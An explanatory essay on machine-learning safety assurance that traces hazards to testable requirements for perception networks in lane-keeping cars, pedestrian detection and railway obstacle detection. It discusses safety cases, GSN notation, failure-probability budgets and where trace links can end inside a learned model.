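# Tracing machine-learning behaviour to explanations and safety requirements

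## Safety requirements, safety cases and explanations: the basic terms

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that outsiders can check, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Machine learning makes it harder, because a model that learned its task from examples contains no written instructions for a reviewer to read. Developers therefore increasingly offer explanations as part of the evidence. An explanation is information about why or how a model produced its outputs.

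*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines a car that keeps itself in its lane on a US highway. A camera films the road, a neural network picks out the lane markings in each frame, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the middle of the lane, and a controller sets the steering angle. The network is the only learned part. If it mistakes road debris or a fragment of worn paint for a lane marking, the estimated middle of the lane shifts and the controller steers towards the wrong place. The car may then leave the road even though every part has worked as built.

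Suppose the manufacturer asks an assessor to accept this function. A UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which automate only part of the driving, states that such support "shall not adversely impact road safety". That requirement is too general to test a car against directly, and the network's overall accuracy would not be enough to show that the function meets it. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that a car may tolerate an isolated wrong frame but a long run of them can lead to a hazard, and that two networks with the same accuracy can differ in whether their errors are isolated or come in long runs. The assessor needs to see what could go wrong, what condition the network must meet to prevent it, what evidence bears on that condition, and why the evidence is enough.

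### Hazards, requirements and trace links

A hazard is a situation that puts people at risk of harm. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road safety agency, identifies five hazards of lane centring, the form of lane keeping that steers continuously. The system may steer too little, so that the car drifts out of its lane, or too much, so that it steers the car out. It may switch off without warning. The handover of control between driver and system may go wrong, and the system may interfere with other systems in the car. The team graded each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often cars are in the situation where it matters, and how easily someone could still avoid the harm. Steering too little received the second-lowest of four grades when the driver was attentive, but the highest when the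 driver may have stopped paying attention.

However, that analysis does not cover the debris or the worn paint. It followed ISO 26262, the car industry's standard on malfunctioning electronics, so it left out failures of perception, such as those caused by poor light. A network can misread a wet road even when no part is broken. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers equipment that works as designed but is still not good enough for its task. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that driver assistance needs both standards, together with ones specific to AI.

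A safety requirement is a stated condition that the system or a component must meet so that a hazard stays acceptably unlikely or mild. For the lane-keeping car, the top requirement is that the vehicle stay within the safe drivable area, with a fixed limit on failures per hour of driving. The requirement holds only within the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system should work. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) limit this domain to UK roads in daylight, so their car would have to hand over control or stop driving itself at night. They also stress that a requirement at this level applies whether or not machine learning is used to meet it.

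*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) takes its definitions of verification and validation from an international forum of medical-device regulators. Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Validation confirms that it fulfils the requirements of its intended use, which includes checking whether the specified requirements were the right ones. For example, a lane detector passes verification if it keeps its errors under the specified limit, but only validation would reveal that the limit is too high to keep the car in its lane.

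Trace links connect these pieces. Each is a recorded and justified connection between two items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. *Safety Evidence Traceability*, by Nair, de la Vara and colleagues, lists the connections that suppliers of critical systems may need to record: between documents, between evidence and the claims it supports, between versions of the same item, and between a result and the technique that produced it. Much of their value comes when something changes. If the manufacturer fits a new camera, the links show which tests used images from the old one. A link can also connect a claim to evidence against it. In one of the paper's examples, a review supports the claim that the requirements are accurate, but a record of the reviewer's competence weakens that claim.

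### The safety case and its notation

A safety case gathers all this into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. (Assurance case is the wider term, and many writers use the two interchangeably.) Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so engineers often draw them. The usual drawing method is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines its elements. Four of them are enough to sketch an argument about the lane detector:

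| Element | Role | Shape | Lane-detector example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | Rectangle | The lane detector meets its safety requirements |
| Context | The scope within which the claim holds | Rounded box | US highways, in the weather and light that the operational design domain lists |
| Strategy | How smaller claims add up to the larger one | Parallelogram | Argument over each weather condition in turn |
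| Solution | A reference to evidence | Circle | Results of tests on images taken in rain |

Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and run from the goal down to the evidence. Arrows with hollow heads attach the context. A strategy cannot lead directly to a solution, so a finished diagram would put a smaller goal between them, for instance "the lane detector meets its requirements in rain". Two further elements mark the weak points of an argument. A justification gives the reason for a step, and an assumption is a statement the writer deliberately leaves without support.

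The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using the notation does not make an argument true, but it does help critics challenge specific parts of the argument. For example, an assessor looking at these four boxes can ask whether the rain images came from the same type of camera as the one in the car, or whether any of the smaller claims covers rain at night.

### Why training breaks the trace

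In conventional software, the code links requirements to the evidence that they are met. Suppose lane centring must switch off when the driver signals a turn. A programmer writes a few lines of code to implement this requirement, and a tester runs them with the indicator on and off. A reviewer can then trace the requirement to the code and the test, or trace any line back to its requirement, and can easily spot code that has no requirement. Some standards require suppliers to provide these traces, and Nair and colleagues cite the aviation software standard DO-178C as an example.

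Developers train a network to recognise lane markings instead of writing the instructions themselves. They collect images, people label the markings in them, and a training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels closely enough. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe this process for supervised learning in general. The training set consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), here images and their labels. An unknown function *f* links each input to its label, and training looks for a function *h* that approximates *f* by minimising a loss, a measure of how far apart the two are. A safety requirement can influence the choice of images and of the loss, but no separate part of *h* corresponds to it. Each parameter helps process many images, and a reviewer who opens the file finds numbers,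 with no section that deals with rain or worn paint. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, written for a group of mostly French aerospace, rail and car organisations, describe a learned component's behaviour as determined by data and a classical component's as determined by instructions.

Testing also provides weaker evidence when the input is an image. Two tests cover an indicator that is either on or off, but a single high-definition video frame holds more than six million values, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the frames that a camera might deliver. A passed test on one image therefore supports a claim about similar images only if someone can specify which images the network processes in a similar way.

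The top of the chain is also weaker because developers tend to choose machine learning for tasks that they cannot specify in full. Jia and colleagues observe that developers in medicine often use human performance as the standard instead, although clinicians vary and may disagree about the best treatment. Shahbeigi and colleagues used an established template to write a requirement for the lane detector. The result required the detector to pass on lane positions whenever markings are visible. They judged this insufficient because it sets no limit on error and leaves out both the variation in road conditions and the dependence on data.

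The University of York's response is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). Developers decide which system requirements apply to the learned component, translate them into requirements on the model, specify and check the data, train the model, verify it on unseen data, and test it inside the full system. Each stage produces a piece of GSN argument, and together the pieces form the component's safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to emergency braking for pedestrians and reports that the process yields 34 items of evidence. AMLAS records the correctness of the system requirements as an assumption and chiefly addresses models that finish learning before they enter service. Paterson and colleagues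 note that large language models are not its main concern. Shahbeigi and colleagues, three of whom helped write the original guidance, add that it gives only high-level advice on how to specify the requirements.

### Kinds of explanation

Even if the lane detector passes every test, an assessor may still wonder whether it finds the lane from the paint or from something that usually runs beside the paint, such as a guardrail. Both methods would give the same answer on the test roads, but not where roadworks have moved the lane away from the rail. An explanation might show which method the detector uses, even if test scores never do. Jia and colleagues see this as a contribution to validation, because clinicians can at least check that a model's predictions rest on medically sensible factors when nobody has written the requirements down in full. They also conclude that explanations alone are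 not sufficient to assure safety.

The word "explanation" covers several different things. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula, is its own explanation because a person can follow its workings directly. Even a linear formula becomes hard to read, though, when it has hundreds of inputs. Most other kinds of explanation exist because many models are too complex to follow directly. Feature attribution scores each input by its contribution to the output. One such method, SHAP, treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them as winnings. For a camera image, the scores can form a saliency map, a picture highlighting the pixels that contributed most.

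A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the model would have given a different output. For example, it might show that the model would not have detected a false lane marking if the same stretch of road had no shadow. Influential training examples are the cases in the training data that most affected the trained model, and they can help a developer find a batch of badly labelled images. A structural causal model is a graph of directed cause-and-effect relations, with rules for computing what an intervention would change. If it represents how low sun causes glare and glare causes missed lane markings, developers could use it to predict the effect of a better lens coating. Written reasoning is text in which a language model sets out steps towards its answer. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but those steps may not have produced the answer.

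An explanation's evidence type, the form of its output, limits the claims it can support. A saliency map of one frame may indicate that the network relied on the paint in that frame, but it cannot establish that the network will ignore guardrails on other roads. A safety requirement usually concerns all the roads in the operational design domain.

### The three links

An explanation can therefore support a safety case only through a chain of three links, and each can fail while the other two hold.

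To turn a hazard such as "the car leaves its lane" into a safety requirement, engineers have to state a condition on the network whose violation a tester could detect. If the condition is wrong, a network can satisfy it completely and still steer the car out of its lane.

A model's behaviour is what it outputs on given inputs, and how those outputs change when the inputs change. An explanation of that behaviour is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model actually does. Developers need to test whether explanations are faithful because a false one can look as convincing as a true one.

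Linking an explanation to a requirement means judging whether the behaviour it faithfully describes is acceptable under that requirement. For example, a map may accurately show that the detector relies on guardrails, which counts against the detector. Developers therefore need a criterion, derived from the requirement, for what the model should and should not rely on. An explanation that meets this criterion is consistent with the requirement. Developers need to set the criterion before they see the maps, because otherwise they can fit it to whatever the maps show.

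## How a hazard becomes a requirement that a model can be tested against

Shahbeigi and colleagues require their lane-keeping car to stay within the safe drivable area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or less than one failure in 100 million hours of driving. No manufacturer could confirm this on the road, because showing it with 95% confidence would require test cars to drive for about 300 million hours (34,000 years) without leaving the area once. Engineers therefore split the requirement into smaller ones on parts of the car, and keep splitting until they reach conditions they can check on a set of images. The case study does this over four levels and labels its steps with references to the paragraphs that justify them, so a reader can check each step.

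### From the vehicle to the network

The case study assumes a car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.7 m wide, travelling at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) without overtaking. A centred car therefore has 0.95 m to spare on each side. The perception system, which includes the network and the tracker, may misjudge the car's lateral position by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row. When the network finds no marking, the tracker may extrapolate from earlier detections for up to 0.94 seconds.

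| Level | What the requirement limits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leaving the safe drivable area | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Lateral error above 0.66 m | 143 consecutive frames, broken with probability 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolation from old detections | 0.94 s |
| Component | Consecutive frames without a detected marking | Fewer than 94 |
| Model | Accuracy | At least 0.889 |
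| Model | Recall | Above 0.910 |
| Model | Precision | Above 0.995 |
| Model | Mean squared error of correct detections | Below "0.66 m" |

The component level has four requirements. One applies the 0.66 m tolerance to the left and right lane boundaries that the network reports. Another sets a minimum length of 30 cm, so that the network does not treat road debris or a scrap of worn paint as a lane marking. A third requires the network to reliably detect the markings that matter for safety, and the last limits how long it may go without detecting any.

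A machine-learning developer cannot train a model directly against these requirements, so the last step is to translate them into standard measures of model performance. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true positions of correctly detected markings.

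These measures count all errors of one kind equally, although some are more dangerous than others. Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish three false reports, which precision counts equally: a marking reported where none exists, one reported too far away and one reported too close. They consider the first and third, along with missed markings, more likely to make the car leave its lane. They recommend weighting errors by hazard, but the thresholds do not yet include such weights.

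### A syntax for requirements on learned components

The template that produced their first, inadequate requirement for the lane detector was EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. To replace it, Shahbeigi and colleagues extended FRET, a template for components that behave deterministically, with slots for probability and for the number of inputs. A requirement on a learned component then takes this form:

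[{context}] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

The right-hand column below fills the slots for the lane detector as an illustration.

| Slot | What the writer must state | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operational design domain where the requirement holds | US highway in sunshine |
| Condition | When it applies | When lane markings are present |
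| Metric | The measured quantity | Lateral displacement error |
| Relation and acceptance criteria | The threshold | Shall not exceed 0.66 m |
| Input number | The window of inputs | For more than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How often the network may break the limit | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
| Confidence | How sure the evidence must make the assessor | 95% |

Requirements written as ordinary sentences leave more room for mistakes. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) includes a requirement that where there is no sign, a stop-sign detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This presumably means that the detector should report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, but read literally, it would also allow a false sign in 99% of them. A separate slot for the probability of failure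 removes the ambiguity.

The confidence slot is still ambiguous. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how often the condition must hold, for instance at least 90% of the time, and as the uncertainty about the requirement. A network that stays within its limit 90% of the time is very different from one that an assessor is 90% sure will always stay within it. They defer further work on the slot to a follow-up paper.

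### What makes a link justified

A table can link each requirement to the one above it, but it does not show that meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, argue that each step also needs an explanation of why it is sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles that Hawkins applies, also requires both a trace and a justification.

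*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) states the underlying condition with a formula from the requirements engineers Zave and Jackson: D, S ⊨ R. If the assumptions about the environment (D) are true and the machine meets its specification (S), the requirement (R) must hold. If the assumptions are false, a machine can meet its specification and still break the requirement.

Readers can check the number in a requirement when the reasoning behind it is written out. Gauerhof and colleagues require their car to identify pedestrians from 50 m away, because a car at 60 km/h that loses 20 km/h each second needs "around 50 metres" to stop. It would actually stop in about 25 m. It would travel 50 m in the three seconds of braking only if it did not slow down. The mistake happens to be on the safe side, since it leaves 25 m for the car to react, but readers can find it only because the paper states the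 speed and the braking rate.

A justified link for the numbers in the lane-centring case has to preserve the probability of failure, the time window, the units and the conditions of use.

### Probability: recomputing the 0.027

A network gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so the randomness in its "failure probability" comes from which images the camera captures on the road. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines this probability as the long-run share of inputs on which the model is wrong, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

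Shahbeigi and colleagues took their failure budgets from data in Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023). *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* sorts 2,629 disengagements of self-driving test cars in California by the function involved. A disengagement is a case where the driver or the system ended automated driving. Perception accounts for 1,229 of them and lane detection for 157. Multiplying each function's share of the total by 10⁻⁸ gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ for perception and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for lane detection, which match the budgets in the case study.

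Dividing the budget this way is convenient but poorly justified, because a function that caused more problems in the past receives a larger allowance, whether or not its failures were dangerous. Richter and colleagues also had to assume that disengagements reflect failure rates. Their estimate for lane detection, 4.76 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, is about 800,000 times the budget. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes an alternative that derives each function's required reliability from a model of how malfunctions contribute to accidents.

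The next step turns 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ into a limit on single frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that errors persist because neighbouring frames look alike, so they let the failure probability grow by 5% with each frame and require the "cumulative failure probability" over 143 frames to stay below the budget. They report that the initial probability must then be below 0.027. They do not show the working. The following reconstruction reproduces their figure by multiplying the probabilities of all 143 frames, with *p* for the first:

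*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The powers of 1.05 add up to 10,153, which is 143 × 71. Taking the 143rd root of both sides gives

*p* < (6 × 10⁻¹⁰)^(1/143) × 1.05⁻⁷¹ = 0.862 × 0.0313 = 0.027

A probability cannot exceed 1, but the one in this product passes 1 at about frame 74 and is above 27 by the end. Capping it at 1 relaxes the bound to about 0.24. Any run of errors that lasts 30 frames is then certain to continue to frame 143, so only the first 30 frames restrict *p*.

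The bound has a recorded link to the hazard, but the safety target barely affects it, contributing only the factor of 0.862 in the last line. Replacing 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with one in a thousand would move the bound from 0.027 to 0.030, and a target of 1, which demands nothing, would give 0.031. The bound depends far more on the assumed growth rate of 5% a frame. A rate of 4% would give 0.053, and 6% would give 0.014. The paper calls the growth model conservative but cites no measurement for the 5%.

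The calculation also applies the 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which appears to be a budget per hour, to a single window of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 such windows. Correcting for this barely changes the 0.027, for the reason just given, but lowers the capped bound from 0.24 to about 0.19.

How long real errors persist matters far more. At this speed the car moves only 31 cm between frames, so whatever caused an error in one frame is probably still in view in the next. Under the 5% model, the chance of a second wrong frame immediately after the first is still below 3%. If each wrong frame instead had a 95% chance of leading to another, the first frame's failure probability would have to stay below about one in a million to meet the same budget. Only measurements on continuous video could show which assumption is closer to the truth.

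Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that some failures fall outside any such model. A gap in the training data can make the network fail every time a particular situation arises. They write that developers must eliminate these failures and must repeat the safety process if they find any reproducible failure in validation.

### From 0.027 to the accepted thresholds

A failure rate of 0.027 per frame implies an accuracy of at least 0.973, but the requirement accepts 0.889, which allows four times as many wrong frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that they balanced the stricter figure against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". This could be reasonable, since a tracker that bridges short gaps, for example, makes a missed marking less dangerous. But they give no figure for how much the mitigations contribute. An assessor would need that figure and a requirement that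 keeps each mitigation in place. Otherwise a later team could simplify the tracker without noticing that the network's threshold depended on it.

The recall and precision figures also depend on a requirement that the component must go fewer than 94 consecutive frames without detecting a marking. From this, the paper derives a limit of 0.798 on the share of frames in which the network reports no marking, whether it missed one or there was none to find. The limit follows if every frame has the same, independent probability, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation omits the 5% growth; including it, without a cap, would give a limit of about 0.08. Two neighbouring requirements on the same video therefore rest on incompatible assumptions about how errors persist.

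Shahbeigi and colleagues then looked for combinations of errors that satisfy both limits, and arrived at thresholds of 0.910 for recall and 0.995 for precision. These make the accuracy requirement redundant, because any network that meets both has an accuracy of at least 0.906. However, they do not guarantee the original bound of 2.7%, because a network that only just meets them can be wrong in over 9% of frames. Its error rate would stay below 2.7% only if at least 71% of the frames contained no marking to detect, which would be unusual in a test set for a lane detector on a marked highway.

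### Time windows: averages and runs

The perception requirement limits how long an error may last, whereas the model thresholds are averages over a test set.

The mean squared error is the clearest example of how such an average can hide a long run of errors. If a network places the markings perfectly in the first 850 of 1,000 consecutive test frames and 2 m off in the last 150, its mean squared error is 0.6, which passes. But a controller that followed those detections would steer the car out of its lane, and the run of errors is longer than the 143 frames that the perception requirement allows.

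Testers could run the network and the tracker together on continuous recordings and measure the longest run of errors above 0.66 m, though this requires more equipment than scoring separate images. Gauerhof and colleagues required their detector to miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. Their data followed each pedestrian from frame to frame, but they had no processing pipeline to evaluate the requirement. They instead reported a log-average miss rate, a standard summary of misses across images. It was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Neither figure shows whether the misses were isolated or consecutive.

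Pai's aviation example keeps the window in the calculation. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the pilots if they approach one. The safety assessment allows the network and its supporting software to miss a sign with a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The system has 12 images in which to find the sign, and confirms it if at least 6 of them contain a detection. Failure therefore means at least 7 misses. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives

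P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images are misses. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which makes the chance of missing the sign about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The threshold visibly depends on the target, the window and the rule for confirming a detection, so a reader can see what would have to change if the camera took fewer images.

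Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, since they show the same sign moments apart. He argues that developers may assume independence to set the requirement, as long as they do not use that assumption to verify that the system meets it. This is only half convincing, because meeting the per-image requirement does not guarantee meeting the one above it. If the network recognises nine signs out of ten in every image, and the tenth, perhaps a faded one, in none, its miss rate per image is exactly 0.1, as required. But the system fails at one sign in ten, 500 times the allowed rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai does keep this limit as a separate requirement and wants developers to verify it on realistic, correlated data. That test would catch the faded sign, provided the data included enough different signs.

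The same problem affects how much data is needed. Pai calculates that confirming the network's error rate to within 0.012 takes at least 26,393 independent samples. Twelve images of one sign provide far less evidence than twelve independent samples, so a few long recordings could supply 26,393 images without being enough to confirm the error rate that precisely.

### Units: metres, frames and overlapping boxes

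The last model requirement limits the mean squared error to "0.66 m", but a squared distance is measured in square metres. Correcting only the unit would not be enough, because a mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m, which is more than the perception requirement allows. To keep the typical error at 0.66 m, the limit would have to be about 0.44 m². Even then, the error in a single frame could be larger, because the limit applies only to the average.

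Counting time in frames is also risky. The case study does not state a frame rate, but it equates 0.94 seconds with 94 frames, which implies 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 m. The pedestrian detector's camera takes 30 images a second. If a manufacturer fitted such a camera to the lane-keeping car and kept the limit of 143 frames, the error could last almost five seconds, during which the car would travel nearly 150 m. The requirement could avoid this by giving the limit in seconds or by stating the frame rate as an assumption.

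Sometimes the measure changes between levels. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and works out how often the car may miss any one sign. He then considers how many frames the car needs to react, and requires the detector to find the sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. The detector must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The requirement on the model replaces these figures with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines recall, precision and the quality of the predicted boxes.

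This score judges a predicted box by its overlap with the true box, not by its error in metres. The overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The same overlap can mean a small error in metres for a nearby sign and a large one for a distant sign. Hawkins notes that developers must therefore justify the threshold, and asks them to show that any overlap low enough to fail also means an error above the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, developers have to show the converse, that every sign placed more than 1.2 metres off also fails the overlap test. Otherwise, a dangerous error could count as a correct detection.

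Software could find some of these problems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes specification as a persistent bottleneck because safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports and experts' knowledge. It proposes that large AI models draft candidate requirements, and that formal consistency checks, empirical evidence and human reviewers establish whether they are valid. A consistency check would catch metres written in place of square metres, but it could not determine whether an accuracy of 0.889 is enough, since that depends on what the rest of the car does.

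### Conditions: partial operating domains

These thresholds hold only under stated conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues derive them for one partial operating domain (POD), a subset of the operational design domain that describes a specific situation. They represent each POD as a tree, with branches for scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements such as other traffic. For example, the starting tree, POD₀, has sunshine under "weather", while POD₁ has rain. Merging them produces a tree with both, and the team adds further PODs until the merged tree covers every condition that could affect the network.

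Experts decide which conditions belong in the tree. Road surface quality does because it affects how markings look, while air temperature may not. The team records what it leaves out so that a reviewer can compare the finished tree with the full operational design domain. If a new POD reveals a condition that nobody had considered, the team updates the tree and the requirements together. The result is a set of pairs, each containing a performance requirement and the PODs in which it must hold. AMLAS, by contrast, treats performance and robustness as separate requirements.

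Checking a requirement separately in each POD prevents good results in common conditions from hiding failures in rare ones. Suppose 5% of the test images show rain, and the network is right on only half of those but on about 97% of the others. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%, well above the threshold. Checking the requirement in the rain POD alone would expose the failure.

However, a merged tree lists conditions without showing which combinations the team has covered. If one POD has rain by day and another has sunshine at night, the merged tree contains both rain and night, although no POD combines them. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, use grids to set out combinations. They list 22 ways in which a car's camera can degrade, such as lens scratches, ageing electronics and distortion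 from the windscreen, and give each two or three states. Each row of a grid is one combination and yields a requirement. They remove combinations that contradict known dependencies, for instance between scratches and obstructions on the lens.

The paper builds a separate grid for each of five types of degradation, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows, or 252 in total. This keeps the number manageable, but no row combines a scratched lens with low light, because these belong to different types. Combining all five grids would produce about 80 million rows, before adding weather, road or traffic conditions. The paper leaves the choice of which PODs are critical enough to test first to future work. Whoever makes that choice also has to justify the omissions, because the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour applies to every hour the car drives within its operational design domain, including hours in untested combinations.

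## What a requirement can be traced to inside a learned model

Once a team has a testable requirement, such as a limit on missed lane markings in rain, it has to link that requirement to whatever fulfils it. In conventional software, this is a piece of code. An experiment that Mäder describes in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) suggests that such links are useful. When 71 people worked on programming tasks from existing projects, those with trace links finished 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. But the links helped because they led programmers to code they could read.

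In the same collection, Borg, Englund and Durán ask where a link should end when a requirement is implemented by a deep neural network, which reviewers cannot read in this way. They propose three possible end points: a protective wrapper around the opaque network, an interpretable model of the network, and the examples that developers used to train and test it. Their paper is a research plan and does not choose between them. Two years later, in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), Borg still listed "how deeply we should trace from critical requirements" as something engineers needed to find out.

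### A protective wrapper

A wrapper, or safety cage, is a separate component that checks the network's inputs or outputs and overrides the network when a check fails. It is usually conventional software, so engineers can trace a requirement to its code as usual. In doing so, they claim that the system stays safe whatever the network does, which a single dangerous output that passes every check would disprove.

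The French company CLEARSY tried this approach in a study for the International Union of Railways, which it describes in *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* A network examines images and proposes that the track ahead is clear. A controller then checks the proposal against rules about the track, such as the gauge (the distance between the rails), whether the rails are parallel and how sharply they curve. According to CLEARSY, safety "relies solely on the controller", so nobody has to justify how the network works.

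This arrangement suits tasks where an answer is much easier to check than to find. Finding rails in a picture takes a network, but a short program can check that two lines stay a fixed distance apart. But these rules only catch paths that no real track could follow. If the network drew a regular pair of rails through a fallen tree, the proposal would satisfy all of them. To catch that mistake, the controller would also need to check the proposal against the image or another sensor.

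The lane-keeping car could have a similar gap. A wrapper might reject detected markings that are not about 3.7 m apart or that jump sideways between frames, which should catch many pieces of debris mistaken for markings. But roadworks sometimes leave old markings beside new ones. If the network follows the old pair, the wrapper would accept them because they are the right distance apart and do not jump, and the car would steer into the wrong place.

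*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for the UK's defence research laboratory, divides a monitor of this kind into three guards, which cover the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. It also requires a separate claim that justifies the combination. This claim matters because checks can fail at the same time as the network. Suppose glare causes a tenth of a network's errors. A wrapper that uses the same camera might miss half of those errors, but only one in 1,000 of the others. It would then miss about 5% of all errors, about fifty times its miss rate without glare.

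False alarms need a limit too. A train can usually stop safely when a wrapper intervenes, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause an accident.

### A readable model of the network

Borg, Englund and Durán do not specify what a human-interpretable model of a network would look like. It could be a simpler model, such as a decision tree, trained to imitate the network. It could also be a map of the network's parts, such as a group of units that respond to painted lines.

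Developers who use a simpler model claim that what an assessor learns from reading it also holds for the network. How far this is true depends on how often the two disagree. Whenever the network is wrong, either the simpler model is wrong as well or the two give different answers, so

P(network wrong) ≤ P(simpler model wrong) + P(disagreement)

Suppose an assessor establishes that a decision tree is wrong in at most 1% of frames. The tree can then support the 2.7% bound that Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated for the lane detector only if it disagrees with the network in at most 1.7% of frames. Developers can measure disagreement without labelling the video, because comparing two answers does not require knowing the right one. But if all the disagreements occur in heavy rain, an assessor who reads the tree learns little about how the network behaves in those conditions. And if a tree could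 match a perception network this closely, the manufacturer could install the tree instead of the network.

A map of the network's parts comes closer to an ordinary trace link. The claim is that particular units detect painted markings and therefore carry out the requirement. Developers can test this claim by switching those units off. If the network still finds the markings, some of the parts involved are missing from the map. If the network also stops recognising kerbs, the units do more than the map shows. Even after a successful test, the units might respond differently to worn and fresh paint, or other units might override them in untested conditions.

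In rail, at least, neither kind of model offered a practical end point for tracing a requirement in early 2025. Slides from that February by safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on obstacle detection for driverless regional trains, describe AI as a "black box" and list interpretability among the matters that remain unclear. According to a report on safe.trAIn, AI perception systems for such trains had no concrete standards or established development processes. Developers who produced a readable model of their network would therefore also have to persuade an assessor of how to judge it.

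### Training and test examples

Third, developers can link the requirement to data. Borg, Englund and Durán give the example of a million images of pedestrians crossing in various traffic environments. If developers trained the network on these images, the link supports a claim that the network had the opportunity to learn the required behaviour. An audit could refute that claim by finding, for instance, that none of the images shows a pedestrian using a wheelchair. If developers kept the images for testing, the claim is that the network performs well enough on them, and poor test results would refute it.

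Bloomfield and colleagues treat the training data as the source of most of a learned component's detailed functional requirements. They compare it to an engineering model in MATLAB from which a tool generates code. The comparison is only partly right, because engineers can check whether a code generator preserves the meaning of a model for every input, while training only reduces the average loss on the examples. Many different networks could do that equally well. One might recognise pedestrians by their shape, and another by the stripes of the crossing underneath them.

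Still, the comparison gives reviewers something specific to check. Bloomfield and colleagues want the box around a car in a training image to contain the whole car without a wide border, and similar objects to have similar labels. They also suggest grouping images by hazard, for example putting together all the edge cases that relate to one hazardous cause. These group labels are meant to let a reviewer trace a requirement to the images that concern it, and the network does not use them in training.

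The groups also help developers interpret test results, because test sets often contain a larger share of rare events than the road does. Suppose half the pedestrians in a test set appear at night, compared with only 2% on the road, and the network misses 4% of pedestrians at night and 1% of all others. It would miss 2.5% of pedestrians in the test set but only about 1.1% on the road. Developers can convert one figure into the other only if they have recorded which images were taken at night.

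### The general-case objection

Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops at which experts searched the group's templates for defeaters, meaning reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. One defeater, which applies to every link that ends in data, is that developers can trace a requirement to training data, learning parameters and test cases, but not to the elements of the model that implement it. They can therefore show that the model handles individual examples, but not that it meets the requirement "in the general case".

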